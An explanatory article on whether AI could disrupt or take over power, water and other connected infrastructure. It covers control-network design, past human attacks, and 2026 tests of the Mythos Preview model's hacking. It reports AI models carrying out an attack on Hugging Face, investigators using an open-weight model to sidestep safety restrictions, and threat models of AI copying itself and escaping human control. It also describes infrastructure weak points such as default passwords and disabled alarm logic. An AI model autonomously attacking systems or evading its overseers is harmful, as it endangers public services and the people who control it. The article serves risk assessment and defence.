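# Whether AI systems can take over or disrupt connected infrastructure, and when they might

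## What taking over infrastructure would require

Connected infrastructure is the networked equipment that delivers power, water, transport and communications, along with the computers that run it. Security specialists, AI companies and governments disagree about whether an AI system could disrupt this equipment or take it over, and the debate intensified in 2026. Sceptics hold that today's systems cannot hack into connected devices and keep running on them, and some doubt that any AI ever will. Others hold that much of the ability already exists and that the rest may follow soon. The two sides often have different feats in mind.

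### From an office network to a pump

A water utility runs two kinds of computer network. Its information technology (IT) network handles email, billing and staff records. Its operational technology (OT) network monitors and controls physical processes. This example follows the usual arrangements described in the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

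Suppose the utility expects a hot afternoon, and a planner in the head office wants more water in a hilltop tank. Only the tank's target level, which engineers call a set point, has to change, from 3.0 metres to 3.5.

The request first has to leave the office network. A firewall usually separates the office network from the control network and passes or blocks traffic according to rules. Often a buffer zone also prevents office computers from communicating directly with control equipment. NIST advises utilities to permit connections only between neighbouring layers of the network. The boundary may also have a gateway, a server that carries data between the control network and the office. *AI in the Breach* (2026), by the industrial-security company Dragos, describes such a gateway in its account of a break-in at a Mexican water utility. That gateway offered both monitoring and control through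 an internal web page with a single password.

The control centre is behind the gateway. Its supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software gathers readings from sites across the district, shows them to operators and sends out new set points. In one of NIST's example layouts, the server polls the sites at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds. When an operator enters 3.5, the server transmits the number to the pumping station by radio, telephone line, cable or satellite.

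A programmable logic controller (PLC) at the station receives the command. A PLC is a small industrial computer that reads sensors and operates valves, pumps, breakers or motors. Its program repeatedly reads the level sensor, compares the reading with the set point, and switches the pump's motor on or off. If the tank is at 3.1 metres and the set point is 3.5, the PLC starts the motor and leaves it running until the sensor reads 3.5. Because this loop runs locally, the pump would normally keep working if the radio link failed.

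An intruder could interfere at several points along this path, with different effects. A false set point would make the PLC drain or overfill the tank while its program ran as the engineers intended. A false reading on the operator's screen would mislead the operator without changing what the pump does.

Some protections are outside the path a remote intruder would take. A safety instrumented system is a set of sensors, logic and valves or switches that brings a process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites typically have one, while a water pump is more likely to have something simpler, such as a float switch that cuts the motor. Engineers used to keep safety systems physically separate from the control network, but NIST notes that some modern designs communicate with it or combine control and safety in one device. PLCs may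 also have a physical key, which a remote intruder cannot turn. NIST advises leaving it in the "Run" position except while somebody is programming the machine.

Utilities separate their networks to different degrees. A utility that needs only readings in the office can install a one-way gateway, which lets data out of the control network and nothing back in. A planner in the office would then have to telephone the control room to request a change. Many utilities want more convenience than that, and field sites often have a remote connection so that engineers can diagnose faults without driving out. NIST warns that utilities can no longer rely on "air gaps", where there is no connection at all, because they keep linking control systems to office networks.

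The age and purpose of OT equipment both help and hinder an attacker. An office computer lasts three to five years, while NIST puts the usual life of OT components at 10 to 15 years, and some systems outlast 20. Office computers often install security updates automatically, but OT operators test each update first and plan outages days or weeks ahead, because a reboot could interrupt a process that supplies a town. Some equipment runs operating systems that the vendor no longer patches, and many systems lack encryption, error logging or even password protection. These weaknesses make the equipment easy to abuse once an attacker reaches it. But the devices also have little spare memory, often run custom programs over unfamiliar protocols, and produce traffic so regular that an odd message stands out if anyone is watching.

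Many household connected devices, such as cameras, thermostats and routers, depend on an internet service that the manufacturer runs. Nobody monitors these devices professionally, and their owners may never update them. Taking over a thousand home cameras would not give an intruder control of a pump, but it could provide a thousand small computers to work from, which is why these devices come up when people ask whether an AI could run outside a data centre. In the industrial internet of things, networked sensors and machines send data through a local gateway to a platform that may be in the cloud.

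### Agents, weights and token budgets

A language model only produces text. An agent is a language model connected to tools so it can take a series of actions towards a goal. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, use the term for systems in which a model interacts with conventional software. In practice, a small program passes the goal to the model, which writes a command. The program runs the command on a computer and returns the output as text, and the model writes the next command. This cycle may repeat thousands of times. An agent's abilities therefore depend on its tools and permissions as well as on the model. For example, it can use a web browser to look up equipment manuals or a stolen login to move around a network.

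A model is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who can copy that file and run it can use the model without a company that could refuse requests or close their account. Many leading models stay on their developers' servers, but anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. *2026*, an article by the security vendor depthfirst, describes an example from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After an attack on its systems, its investigators ran into the safety restrictions of hosted models and finished their work with an open-weight model on their own machines. The file's size also limits where a model can run. A modest model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, which fits on an office server but not on an ordinary PLC. A model running elsewhere could still send instructions to a much smaller program on the PLC.

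Models read and write in tokens, fragments of text that are on average a little shorter than a word. A token budget limits how many tokens, and so how much computation, a model may use in one attempt. If each step of an attack makes an agent read 10,000 tokens and write 500, a budget of one million runs out after about 95 steps, even if the agent is close to its goal. An agent that fails at that budget may succeed with ten times as many tokens, or it may still fail, since a stuck agent can use up any budget. A report that a model "could not" complete an attack therefore means little unless it also gives the token budget.

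### Disrupting, taking over, inhabiting

People often treat three different claims as one. The most modest is that AI can disrupt a service, which means stopping or degrading it for a time. An AI could do this at the pumping station just by switching off the motor. It could also do it without reaching the pump, if it broke into the office network and the utility shut the station down as a precaution.

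Takeover means gaining control of a system and keeping it despite the operator's efforts to regain it. Keeping control is harder than gaining it. The operators of the hilltop tank can correct the set point, unplug the gateway, load a clean copy of the program into the PLC, or send someone to run the pump by hand. NIST lists manual mode, in which people control everything, as one of the basic ways to configure an OT system. An attacker who alters the set point for twenty minutes before an operator changes it back has disrupted the service but hasn't taken it over.

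To inhabit a device, an AI system must run on it or control software that persists on it. Such software could remain on the gateway for a year without causing visible harm. An attacker with a stolen password could stop the pump for a day without leaving any software behind. A report of water outages is therefore weak evidence that AI can inhabit machines, nor does a laboratory demonstration of an AI copying itself between servers provide strong evidence that it can shut off anyone's water.

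It also matters whether people or AI systems carry out the attack. Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, reported a warning from US officials that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device common in critical infrastructure. According to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, OpenAI disclosed that two of its own models, one of them not yet released, carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. That is much closer to AI acting alone, though the victim was a software company and no physical equipment was at stake.

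Many attacks are only partly autonomous. At the Mexican water utility, a person set the tasks and a commercial model did most of the technical work. Testers may call an attack autonomous even if someone gave the model access to the network beforehand. When an attack is described as autonomous, readers can ask who chose the target, who provided the initial access, and whether anyone stepped in when the model got stuck.

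### The abilities that the strongest claim needs

The strongest claim is that an AI system, acting alone, could take over infrastructure in many places and keep control of it. Guo and colleagues follow what security analysts call the kill chain and divide a cyberattack into seven steps, from scouting the target to acting on it. Their account is built around software systems and doesn't treat physical equipment such as pumps and breakers separately, so a list of five abilities is more useful for infrastructure.

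1. Break in. The system needs a password or a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what they should not, along with an exploit, a working method of using the flaw. The most valuable kind is a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it.

2. Spread through a network. The first machine is rarely the one that matters. From an office laptop the system would have to map its surroundings, collect further passwords, find the gateway and cross into the control network.

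3. Produce a physical effect. Inside the control network the system meets numbers whose meaning depends on the plant: one may be a tank level, another a motor speed. NIST remarks that understanding the physical consequences often takes both OT specialists and experts in the particular process. An attacker who wants a lasting effect also has to reckon with safety devices and with operators who notice that the tank is overflowing.

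4. Persist on machines. The foothold has to survive restarts, changed passwords and deliberate cleaning. When Guo and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025, they found AI-assisted first access in real attacks but AI-assisted persistence only in research. They also judged the available benchmarks for this part of an attack very limited. That survey describes an earlier generation of models.

5. Do all this at many sites, against defenders. Utilities differ in their equipment, layout and custom programs, so a method that works at one may fail at the next. Each success also risks alerting everyone else.

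Missing any one of these requirements is enough to defeat the strongest claim, that AI systems could take over infrastructure. Weaker claims require much less. For example, disrupting a single poorly protected utility might only require breaking in and causing a crude physical effect, without maintaining access.

### The two positions

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made one of the fullest sceptical arguments in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but doubt that capability will lead to power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". They think engineers already know how to limit that power. Least privilege gives a program only the access its task needs, fail-safes return a malfunctioning system to a safe state,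 and circuit breakers halt it if it crosses a set threshold. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes disaster by acting against the intent of its developer or user, "(by far) the most speculative of the risks". By "speculative" they mean that nobody yet knows whether the risk is zero, and that research could help settle the question.

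Narayanan and Kapoor argue in part that organisations will not let an AI system make consequential decisions until it has performed reliably in lesser ones. That is plausible for a utility buying software, but it has little bearing on an intruder, who doesn't need permission. Against a break-in, their argument has to rest on the infrastructure's defences, and NIST's description of old devices without passwords suggests that these are still patchy. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably take this as a reason to proceed with the infrastructure hardening they recommend.

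Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies' claims, makes a narrower objection about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026 but held back from public release. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he pointed out that the test was run without "sandboxing", which walls a program off from the rest of the machine, and called the result "more of proof of concept than an immediate threat". He added that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same. That offers limited reassurance, because anyone can download those models and nobody can recall them. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus thought the model "probably not as bad as they say" but warned that it might wreak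 havoc even if it was unreliable outside areas such as coding and mathematics.

In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport saw "solid incremental progress more than a nightmarish leap", partly because Mythos scored 83.1% on a cybersecurity benchmark where an earlier Anthropic model scored 66.6%. But the share of failed tasks fell by about half, so these scores don't show whether the step was small.

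Practitioners tend to agree that AI makes attackers faster but doubt that it has changed much else. Specialists told Sabin that AI cuts the time and expertise needed to exploit existing weaknesses. Kudelski Security, a security firm, called the reaction to the Hugging Face incident "more hysterics than reality", and Dragos wrote that autonomous AI disruption of infrastructure was "not currently observed" in real attacks. These observations cover what attackers have done so far, which may be less than what the models could do.

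AI developers, government institutes and security officials are on the other side, and their statements are narrower than the headlines about them. According to Micah Steffenson of Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research laboratory, Anthropic claimed that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser, and that it surpassed all but the most skilled human hackers. Steffenson himself worries about the weaknesses such a model would find in critical systems. "We built the digital world for efficiency, not conflict," he wrote, describing how utilities and hospitals had spent decades connecting those systems while putting off spending on security.

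*UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic* (The Record, 2026) reports a more independent view from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, which found Mythos "more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed". AISI judged the model "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if it already had access to the network. It cautioned that its test networks had no active security team, no monitoring tools and no penalty for getting caught. Ciaran Martin, an Oxford professor, compared the model to a striker who scores freely against teams without a goalkeeper, but he still took the evaluation as proof that AI hacking was advancing "even more rapidly than previously thought".

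Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) interprets Anthropic's own documentation as showing that the Mythos model could operate "with close to full autonomy", and advises against building agents that way because people may lose control of them. Those who warn of autonomous attacks claim least about physical equipment. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), which urges companies to prepare for such attacks, acknowledges that the model stalled on a simulated industrial network and is weakest on custom-built, old and operational technology (OT) systems.

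The disagreement differs from one ability to the next. Few of the sceptics deny that AI can find software flaws, and none of these institutions claims that an AI can already keep control of many utilities while their operators try to regain it.

| Ability | What sceptics dispute | What the other side asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Break in | How large the advance is, and whether tests with protections off reflect real conditions (Marcus, Newport) | AI already finds serious flaws in the most widely used software (Anthropic) |
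| Spread through a network | Whether success in a test carries over to a network that someone is defending | AI can do it on small, weakly defended networks, starting from inside (AISI) |
| Produce a physical effect | Whether AI adds anything specific to industrial systems (Dragos) | Very little so far; the usual argument is that general ability will carry over |
| Persist on machines | Whether an AI that escapes and copies itself is more than a speculative risk (Narayanan and Kapoor) | No finished ability; The Record reported leaked Chinese documents about AI meant to keep covert access |
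| Many sites, against defenders | Whether AI could get past layered defences that AI also strengthens (Narayanan and Kapoor) | AI will increasingly expose organisations that neglect basic security (Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre); AISI found performance against well-defended networks hard to assess |

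## What human attackers have achieved against infrastructure

People were sabotaging industrial equipment over computer networks years before anyone built an AI agent, and AI can be judged against what they achieved. If attackers have already made a water tank overflow by guessing a password, an AI that does the same has demonstrated very little capability. Wrecking machinery has taken well-resourced teams months or years, so an AI that could do that would be much more capable.

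### Exposed devices and default passwords

In November 2023, the controller at a booster station outside Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, that pumps water to two townships displayed the message "You have been hacked". According to Hammer, who compiled US agencies' findings on such attacks in a 2026 newsletter, the controller was connected to the public internet and still had its factory password. The operators took the controller offline and ran the station by hand.

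The same attackers reached many other sites. FBI and CISA's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023), an advisory that the two US agencies and their partners updated in December 2024, reports at least 75 compromised devices in the United States, at least 34 of them in water and wastewater. The agencies blame a group tied to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The devices had either a default password or none. The intruders erased each controller's program and loaded one with no inputs or outputs, so it stopped doing its job. They also renamed devices, changed settings and added passwords to stop engineers reconnecting remotely. This crude attempt at takeover worked only against people off site, because staff at the site could reset a controller to its factory settings or, as at Aliquippa, do without it.

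In January 2024, attackers guessed their way into a control screen at Muleshoe, Texas, and a water tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes, according to a US Treasury statement cited by Hammer. The city took the system offline and switched to manual operation. Such weaknesses are common. The US Environmental Protection Agency reported in May 2024 that over 70% of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic security requirements. The violations included unchanged default passwords and a single login shared by the whole staff.

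A campaign that began by March 2026 went further with the same sort of access. FBI and CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes intruders who copied programs from exposed PLCs and altered or deleted parts of the logic. At one site, the altered program kept the equipment running but overrode the instructions that kept it within safe limits. Some changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so a process could become dangerous without warning. The agencies report operational disruption and financial loss in a few cases.

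The effects on the public have been modest so far. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that attacks on more than 100 exposed water-sector systems in one month caused no significant disruption. In some towns the attackers affected water pressure and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution, according to Sabin. She also cites a *Telegraph* report that Iran-backed hackers caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant, though nobody has said publicly what kind of plant it was or which devices they reached. The 2026 attacks can't all be assumed to be the work of humans without AI help, since NSA (2026) warned in August of AI-generated scripts aimed at PLCs.

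Attackers have also stopped services without tampering with a controller. In February 2020 ransomware, which encrypts files for a ransom, spread from a US gas company's office network to the computers its operators used to monitor a pipeline. The company never lost control of the pipeline, according to Hammer, but shut it for about two days because operators could no longer see what was happening. In 2021 Colonial Pipeline shut its fuel pipeline after attackers got into its business systems through an old remote-access account that required only a password.

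### The Ukrainian blackouts

The first publicly acknowledged power cut caused by hackers happened in Ukraine on 23 December 2015. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, and SANS, a security training institute, reconstructs the attack from public evidence. More than six months before the blackout, the attackers got into the office networks of three regional distribution companies by emailing malicious Office documents to staff. They stole passwords, found the remote connections that led to the control networks, and learned to operate three different control systems.

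On the day, the attackers took over the operators' workstations and used the companies' own software to open circuit breakers, cutting off at least 27 substations and about 225,000 customers. Most of their other actions were meant to slow the recovery. They wiped computers, corrupted the devices that carried commands to the substations, and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls. They had also arranged for the backup power in one company's buildings to fail.

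Power returned within several hours because the companies sent people to operate the equipment manually. Two months later, the companies were still running their networks with reduced functions. E-ISAC and SANS rate the attack's effect on the power system as a whole as low, though they expect the companies would rate it high or critical.

A second attack, in December 2016, was more technically ambitious but cut less power, taking out one transmission substation near Kyiv for about an hour. The attackers' malware could send commands to breakers in the protocols that grid equipment uses, without a person clicking on an operator's screen. E-ISAC and SANS's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017) analyzes that malware. Dragos argued in 2019 that the blackout was meant to be only the first stage. In its account, the attackers also tried to disable the relays that protect lines from dangerous currents,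 so that engineers would damage equipment when they hurried to restore power, but this attempt failed because of mistakes in the code.

### Poland, December 2025

Ten years after the first Ukrainian blackout, attackers hit Polish energy sites during cold, snowy weather. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, blames a group that others have linked to Russia's security service, the FSB. The security companies ESET and Dragos attributed the attack with moderate confidence to a different group (The Hacker News, 2026). Investigators have described the attack in unusual detail.

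CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms. Each had a firewall that accepted remote logins from the internet with only a password. Once inside, the attackers used default passwords to load corrupted software onto the controllers that link a farm to the grid operator, or to delete the controllers' files. The operator lost remote control, but the farms kept generating electricity. According to the report, losing all of them at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

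At a large plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers, the first suspicious activity dated from March 2025, nine months before the attack, although CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same people were responsible. By the time the attackers released a wiper, a program that destroys data, they could move freely through the office network. Security software detected the file changes and stopped the wiper on more than 100 machines. The attackers tried a revised version the same day, but it also failed.

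The attackers had more success at a smaller plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 people. They broke into a wind farm and moved from there into a private mobile network that the grid operator used to reach remote equipment. On that network they found a controller at the heating plant that still had its default password. Through it they reached the plant's own control network, which they explored for about a week. CERT Polska needed more than three months to piece this together for its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, because the attackers had destroyed much of the evidence.

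Early on 29 December the intruder put several PLCs into stop mode and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and the plant's process water treatment system shut down. Staff suspected a contractor's mistake because maintenance was under way. They began resetting the controllers to factory settings and restoring their programs from backups while the intruder was still in the network. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

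AI played a small part even here. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote one function in a separate wiper that the attackers used against a manufacturer. The function was apparently meant to speed up file destruction, but it had the opposite effect.

### Breaking machinery

Stuxnet is the best-documented case of computer code destroying industrial machines. It attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, changing the speed of the centrifuges that spin to separate uranium isotopes while operators saw normal readings. The security company Symantec, which analyzed the code after its discovery in 2010, estimated that five to ten core developers spent about six months writing it and would have needed a copy of the plant's control equipment for testing. Symantec later traced the project's beginnings to 2005. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington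 research group, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium.

The Triton attackers wanted to disable the safety instrumented system, the last line of defence, at a refinery in the Middle East. The security firm FireEye found that they had spent almost a year in the company's networks before they reached the workstation that programmed the safety controllers. The malware they installed in 2017 caused a fault, and the safety system responded as designed. The refinery went through two automatic emergency shutdowns, according to the US Justice Department, which charged a Russian researcher over the attack. After a year of work by specialists, the attack interrupted production, but the safety system's response also alerted the company to it.

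Access to a controller doesn't guarantee control of the physical process it runs. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a programmable logic controller (PLC) can accept a command that doesn't affect the process, or accept a relevant one and then overwrite it the next time its program runs. Even a change that takes effect may fade before it does any harm. An attacker therefore also has to know how the equipment will respond over minutes or hours.

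### Staying on machines

Volt Typhoon, a group that US agencies say works for the Chinese state, has held access to infrastructure networks for longer than any other attacker discussed here. The agencies reported in February 2024 that it had been inside some American networks for at least five years, preparing to disrupt services in a crisis. It used stolen accounts and the tools already on its victims' computers, which made its activity hard to distinguish from that of ordinary staff. It has not caused a known outage, and nobody has seen whether it could keep control of a power station once the operators knew it was there.

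Mirai shows that taking over a very large number of devices requires little intelligence. This small program, which appeared in August 2016, scanned the internet for cameras, routers and video recorders, and tried about 60 common factory usernames and passwords on each. When one worked, Mirai installed itself and the device joined a botnet, a group of hijacked machines that follow orders from a central server. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) found nearly 65,000 infected devices after the first 20 hours, a steady population of 200,000 to 300,000, and a peak of about 600,000. In October 2016, people used Mirai to flood Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, with traffic, and many popular sites were unreachable for hours.

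The copies on the devices followed fixed rules and waited for instructions. They were stored only in working memory, so restarting a camera removed the infection, but the camera could be reinfected within minutes if its password hadn't been changed. Hardly anyone noticed, because infected cameras still worked.

An AI could control devices the way Mirai's operators did, by using a server to direct simple programs on thousands of them. A few young programmers ran Mirai in 2016, and nothing on the devices would have needed to change if software had done the directing. Sceptics are right that a cheap camera lacks the memory to run a capable model, but the model could run elsewhere and direct the camera remotely. Mirai survived because nobody was trying to remove it from most of those machines. An attacker is less likely to find the same neglect at a water company, which would notice if a pump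 stopped.

### Effort and effect

| Case | Preparation | Skill | What failed, and for how long | How service came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, found 2010 | Years | Expert team with knowledge of one plant and equipment to test on | About 1,000 centrifuges, for good | Iran replaced them |
| Ukraine, 2015 | More than six months | Organised team that learned three control systems | At least 27 substations, several hours | Manual operation |
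| Ukraine, 2016 | Long enough to write specialised malware | Expert knowledge of grid protocols | One substation, about an hour | Manual operation |
| Mirai, 2016 | Under three months from first appearance to the Dyn attack | Ordinary programming and a list of passwords | Popular websites, for hours | Dyn fended off the traffic |
| Triton, 2017 | About a year | Specialists in one type of safety controller | A refinery, two emergency shutdowns | Operators restarted it |
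| US water PLCs, from 2023 | Little | Default passwords and some PLC programming | At least 75 devices by January 2024; outages mostly minor | Manual operation, factory resets |
| Muleshoe, 2024 | Little | Password guessing | One tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes | Manual operation |
| Volt Typhoon, reported 2024 | At least five years of access | High, mainly in staying hidden | Nothing known | No outage |
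| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | At least three weeks at some sites | Moderate, with default passwords | Remote control of at least 30 farms | Generation never stopped |
| Smaller Polish heating plant, 2025 | About a week inside the plant's network | Moderate to high, by an unusual route | A turbine and water treatment, briefly | Factory resets and backups |

Disrupting some infrastructure takes little hacking skill. An AI would match the Aliquippa attack if it found one exposed controller and entered the factory password. In all the confirmed US cases that Hammer reviewed, from waterworks to pipelines, the attackers got in through a similar opening. If an AI interrupted a town's water supply, we could infer little about its hacking ability without knowing which defences it had beaten.

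Takeover is much harder than disruption. In these cases, the attackers who caused outages lost control within hours or days, because staff could operate the equipment by hand, reload it or replace it. Those who wanted to do lasting damage to machinery needed long preparation and detailed knowledge of the target. Even then, Triton failed, and so did the second stage of the Kyiv attack, if Dragos is right.

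These cases show what attackers chose to do, which may be less than they could have done. Volt Typhoon, for example, has apparently never tried to use its access for sabotage. There are also signs that attacks in the middle of the range are getting easier. The intruders at the smaller Polish plant stopped a turbine after about a week of exploring, whereas those who attacked Ukraine in 2015 had spent more than six months. The 2026 intruders disabled alarms on controllers that anyone could find online.

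Attackers spent most of the long preparation learning about their targets. E-ISAC and SANS found no exploit code in the 2015 attack and judged that the attackers' greatest strength was the patience to study their victims' systems. Markus Mueller of the industrial-security firm Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers used to need either the devices themselves or long hours with the manuals before they could target a device. An AI that could do that studying in days would make such attacks easier, even if it found no new vulnerabilities.

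## Testing whether AI can break into well-protected software

Most of the intruders described so far got in through a default password or a login exposed to the internet. Software with current updates and its protections switched on is much harder to break into. During 2026, AI companies and outside testers tested whether the newest AI models could break into browsers, operating systems and other widely used programs with these defenses in place.

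### Published flaws, new flaws and chains

Flaws that somebody else has already found are the easiest to exploit. When a vendor releases a patch, anyone can compare the old code with the new to see what was wrong, and machines without the patch stay open to attack. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, call these published flaws "N-days" and attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to them. Many remain unpatched in infrastructure because it is updated slowly.

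Evaluators test this skill by giving a model a published flaw and asking for a working exploit. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two such tests. ExploitBench uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and many other programs. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw. A program then checks for 16 achievements, from triggering the flaw to making V8 run any instructions the attacker chooses, which is called arbitrary code execution. ExploitGym covers 898 repaired flaws in V8, the Linux operating system and other open-source software, and counts an attempt as successful only if it ends in unauthorised code execution.

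Finding a new flaw is a different task, because nobody can tell the model the answer in advance. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tests for this. Anthropic puts a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gives the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses where a mistake might be, and runs the program to check. If the mistake makes the program misuse its memory, a standard tool confirms it automatically. Other mistakes, such as a login page that admits the wrong person, take more judgement to confirm.

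A single flaw rarely gives an attacker full control. Modern operating systems place their code and data at random memory addresses, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know which addresses to target without a second flaw that leaks one. Browsers add more layers of protection. A web page's code runs inside the JavaScript engine, the browser confines the engine in a sandbox, and the operating system limits what the browser itself can do. To take over a computer through a web page, an attacker has to get past every layer, which usually means chaining several flaws together, so a test that leaves out one layer is much easier.

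### From contest machines to Mythos Preview

Automated hacking is older than language models. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which seven machines attacked and repaired software without human help. The software was written for the contest and ran on a simplified operating system. In DARPA's second contest, which ended in August 2025, teams combined language models with older search methods to find flaws in real open-source programs. The finalists found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 that were already in the code.

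A 2024 experiment at the University of Illinois showed how much early agents depended on hints. An agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 published flaws when it had the public description of each one, and 7% when it didn't.

By April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview needed much less help. Carlini and colleagues reported that it had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one that would let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic found that flaw in a series of about a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. With no human help after the initial request, the model also found a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing service of FreeBSD, a related system, and wrote an exploit that gave an outsider complete control of the machine.

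Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was also good at finding flaws but could rarely exploit them. It produced a working exploit for flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. Only one other model on the benchmark's public scoreboard achieved this, on two flaws and with the help of proprietary software.

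Carlini and colleagues also reported that Mythos Preview failed to exploit Linux remotely. It found many flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but Linux's layered defences stopped it from turning any of them into a remote exploit in several thousand scans. It did gain full control of a machine when it started from an ordinary user's account, by chaining two to four flaws. Anthropic's most alarming example was a web page that let an attacker write to the core of a visitor's operating system. The model found the initial browser flaws alone, then Anthropic's researchers worked with it to extend the attack.

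### How special was Mythos Preview?

Security specialists began disputing these claims within days. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, called the announcement "very much a PR play" in Schneier on Security's *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026). He still agreed that the new models write effective exploits without human involvement, and had "no doubt" that AI would transform hacking before people were ready for it. But he questioned whether Mythos Preview deserved so much of the credit, since the security company AISLE had found the same flaws with older and cheaper models.

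*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder, Fort, describes that experiment. Fort cut out the faulty part of FreeBSD's code and showed it to eight small or inexpensive models. All eight spotted the mistake. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one of the eight worked out the whole problem. Fort didn't ask the models to search a complete program or to build and run an exploit, and he acknowledges that Mythos-class models may be better at building exploits. AISLE sells an AI system for finding flaws, so it has a commercial interest in showing that customers don't need Anthropic's model.

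A reader then pointed out that one of the small models also flagged a flaw in the repaired version of the FreeBSD code. Fort tested six models on the repaired code, three times each. Only one correctly classified it as safe every time, and three were wrong every time. If a tool with this error rate scanned an entire operating system, it would produce more false alarms than a human reviewer could handle.

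*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by a writer with a background in penetration testing, collects further evidence against the sceptics. The code-scanning company Semgrep told Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and other models which files contained the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw. But AISLE reports in *System Over Model* that its own scanning software repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw with very small models, without being told where to look. Both results can be right if the software around a model matters as much as AISLE claims.

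Other objections concern what Anthropic left out. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Schneier and David Lie complained that the public had seen a "highlight reel". Anthropic had said that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed. That figure doesn't measure how often the model raised a false alarm before its reports reached a reviewer. By June, in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Schneier denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. He also found it suspicious that almost none of the dangerous flaws had been patched.

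Outside projects have had mixed results. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, had his code scanned and got one confirmed, low-severity vulnerability. According to the essay, he called the model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". But other AI tools had already searched curl thoroughly, and it has fewer ways in than a browser or an operating system. The Decoder's *Mozilla’s agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose* reports that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 previously unknown vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, a bigger target than curl. Mozilla fixed 423 security problems that April, up from a previous monthly record of 76. In Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, the developers recall that AI-written bug reports were mostly known as "unwanted slop" only months earlier.

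Anthropic said that after one month its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, later examined Anthropic's public ledger and counted only 202 fixed findings in 113 projects after five months. The ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones, which made VulnCheck doubt Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its findings were real. The ledger doesn't settle that question, because a duplicate can be a real flaw that someone else reported first, and a finding that hasn't been fixed can also be real. Anthropic blames the delay in fixes on the human review each report needs.

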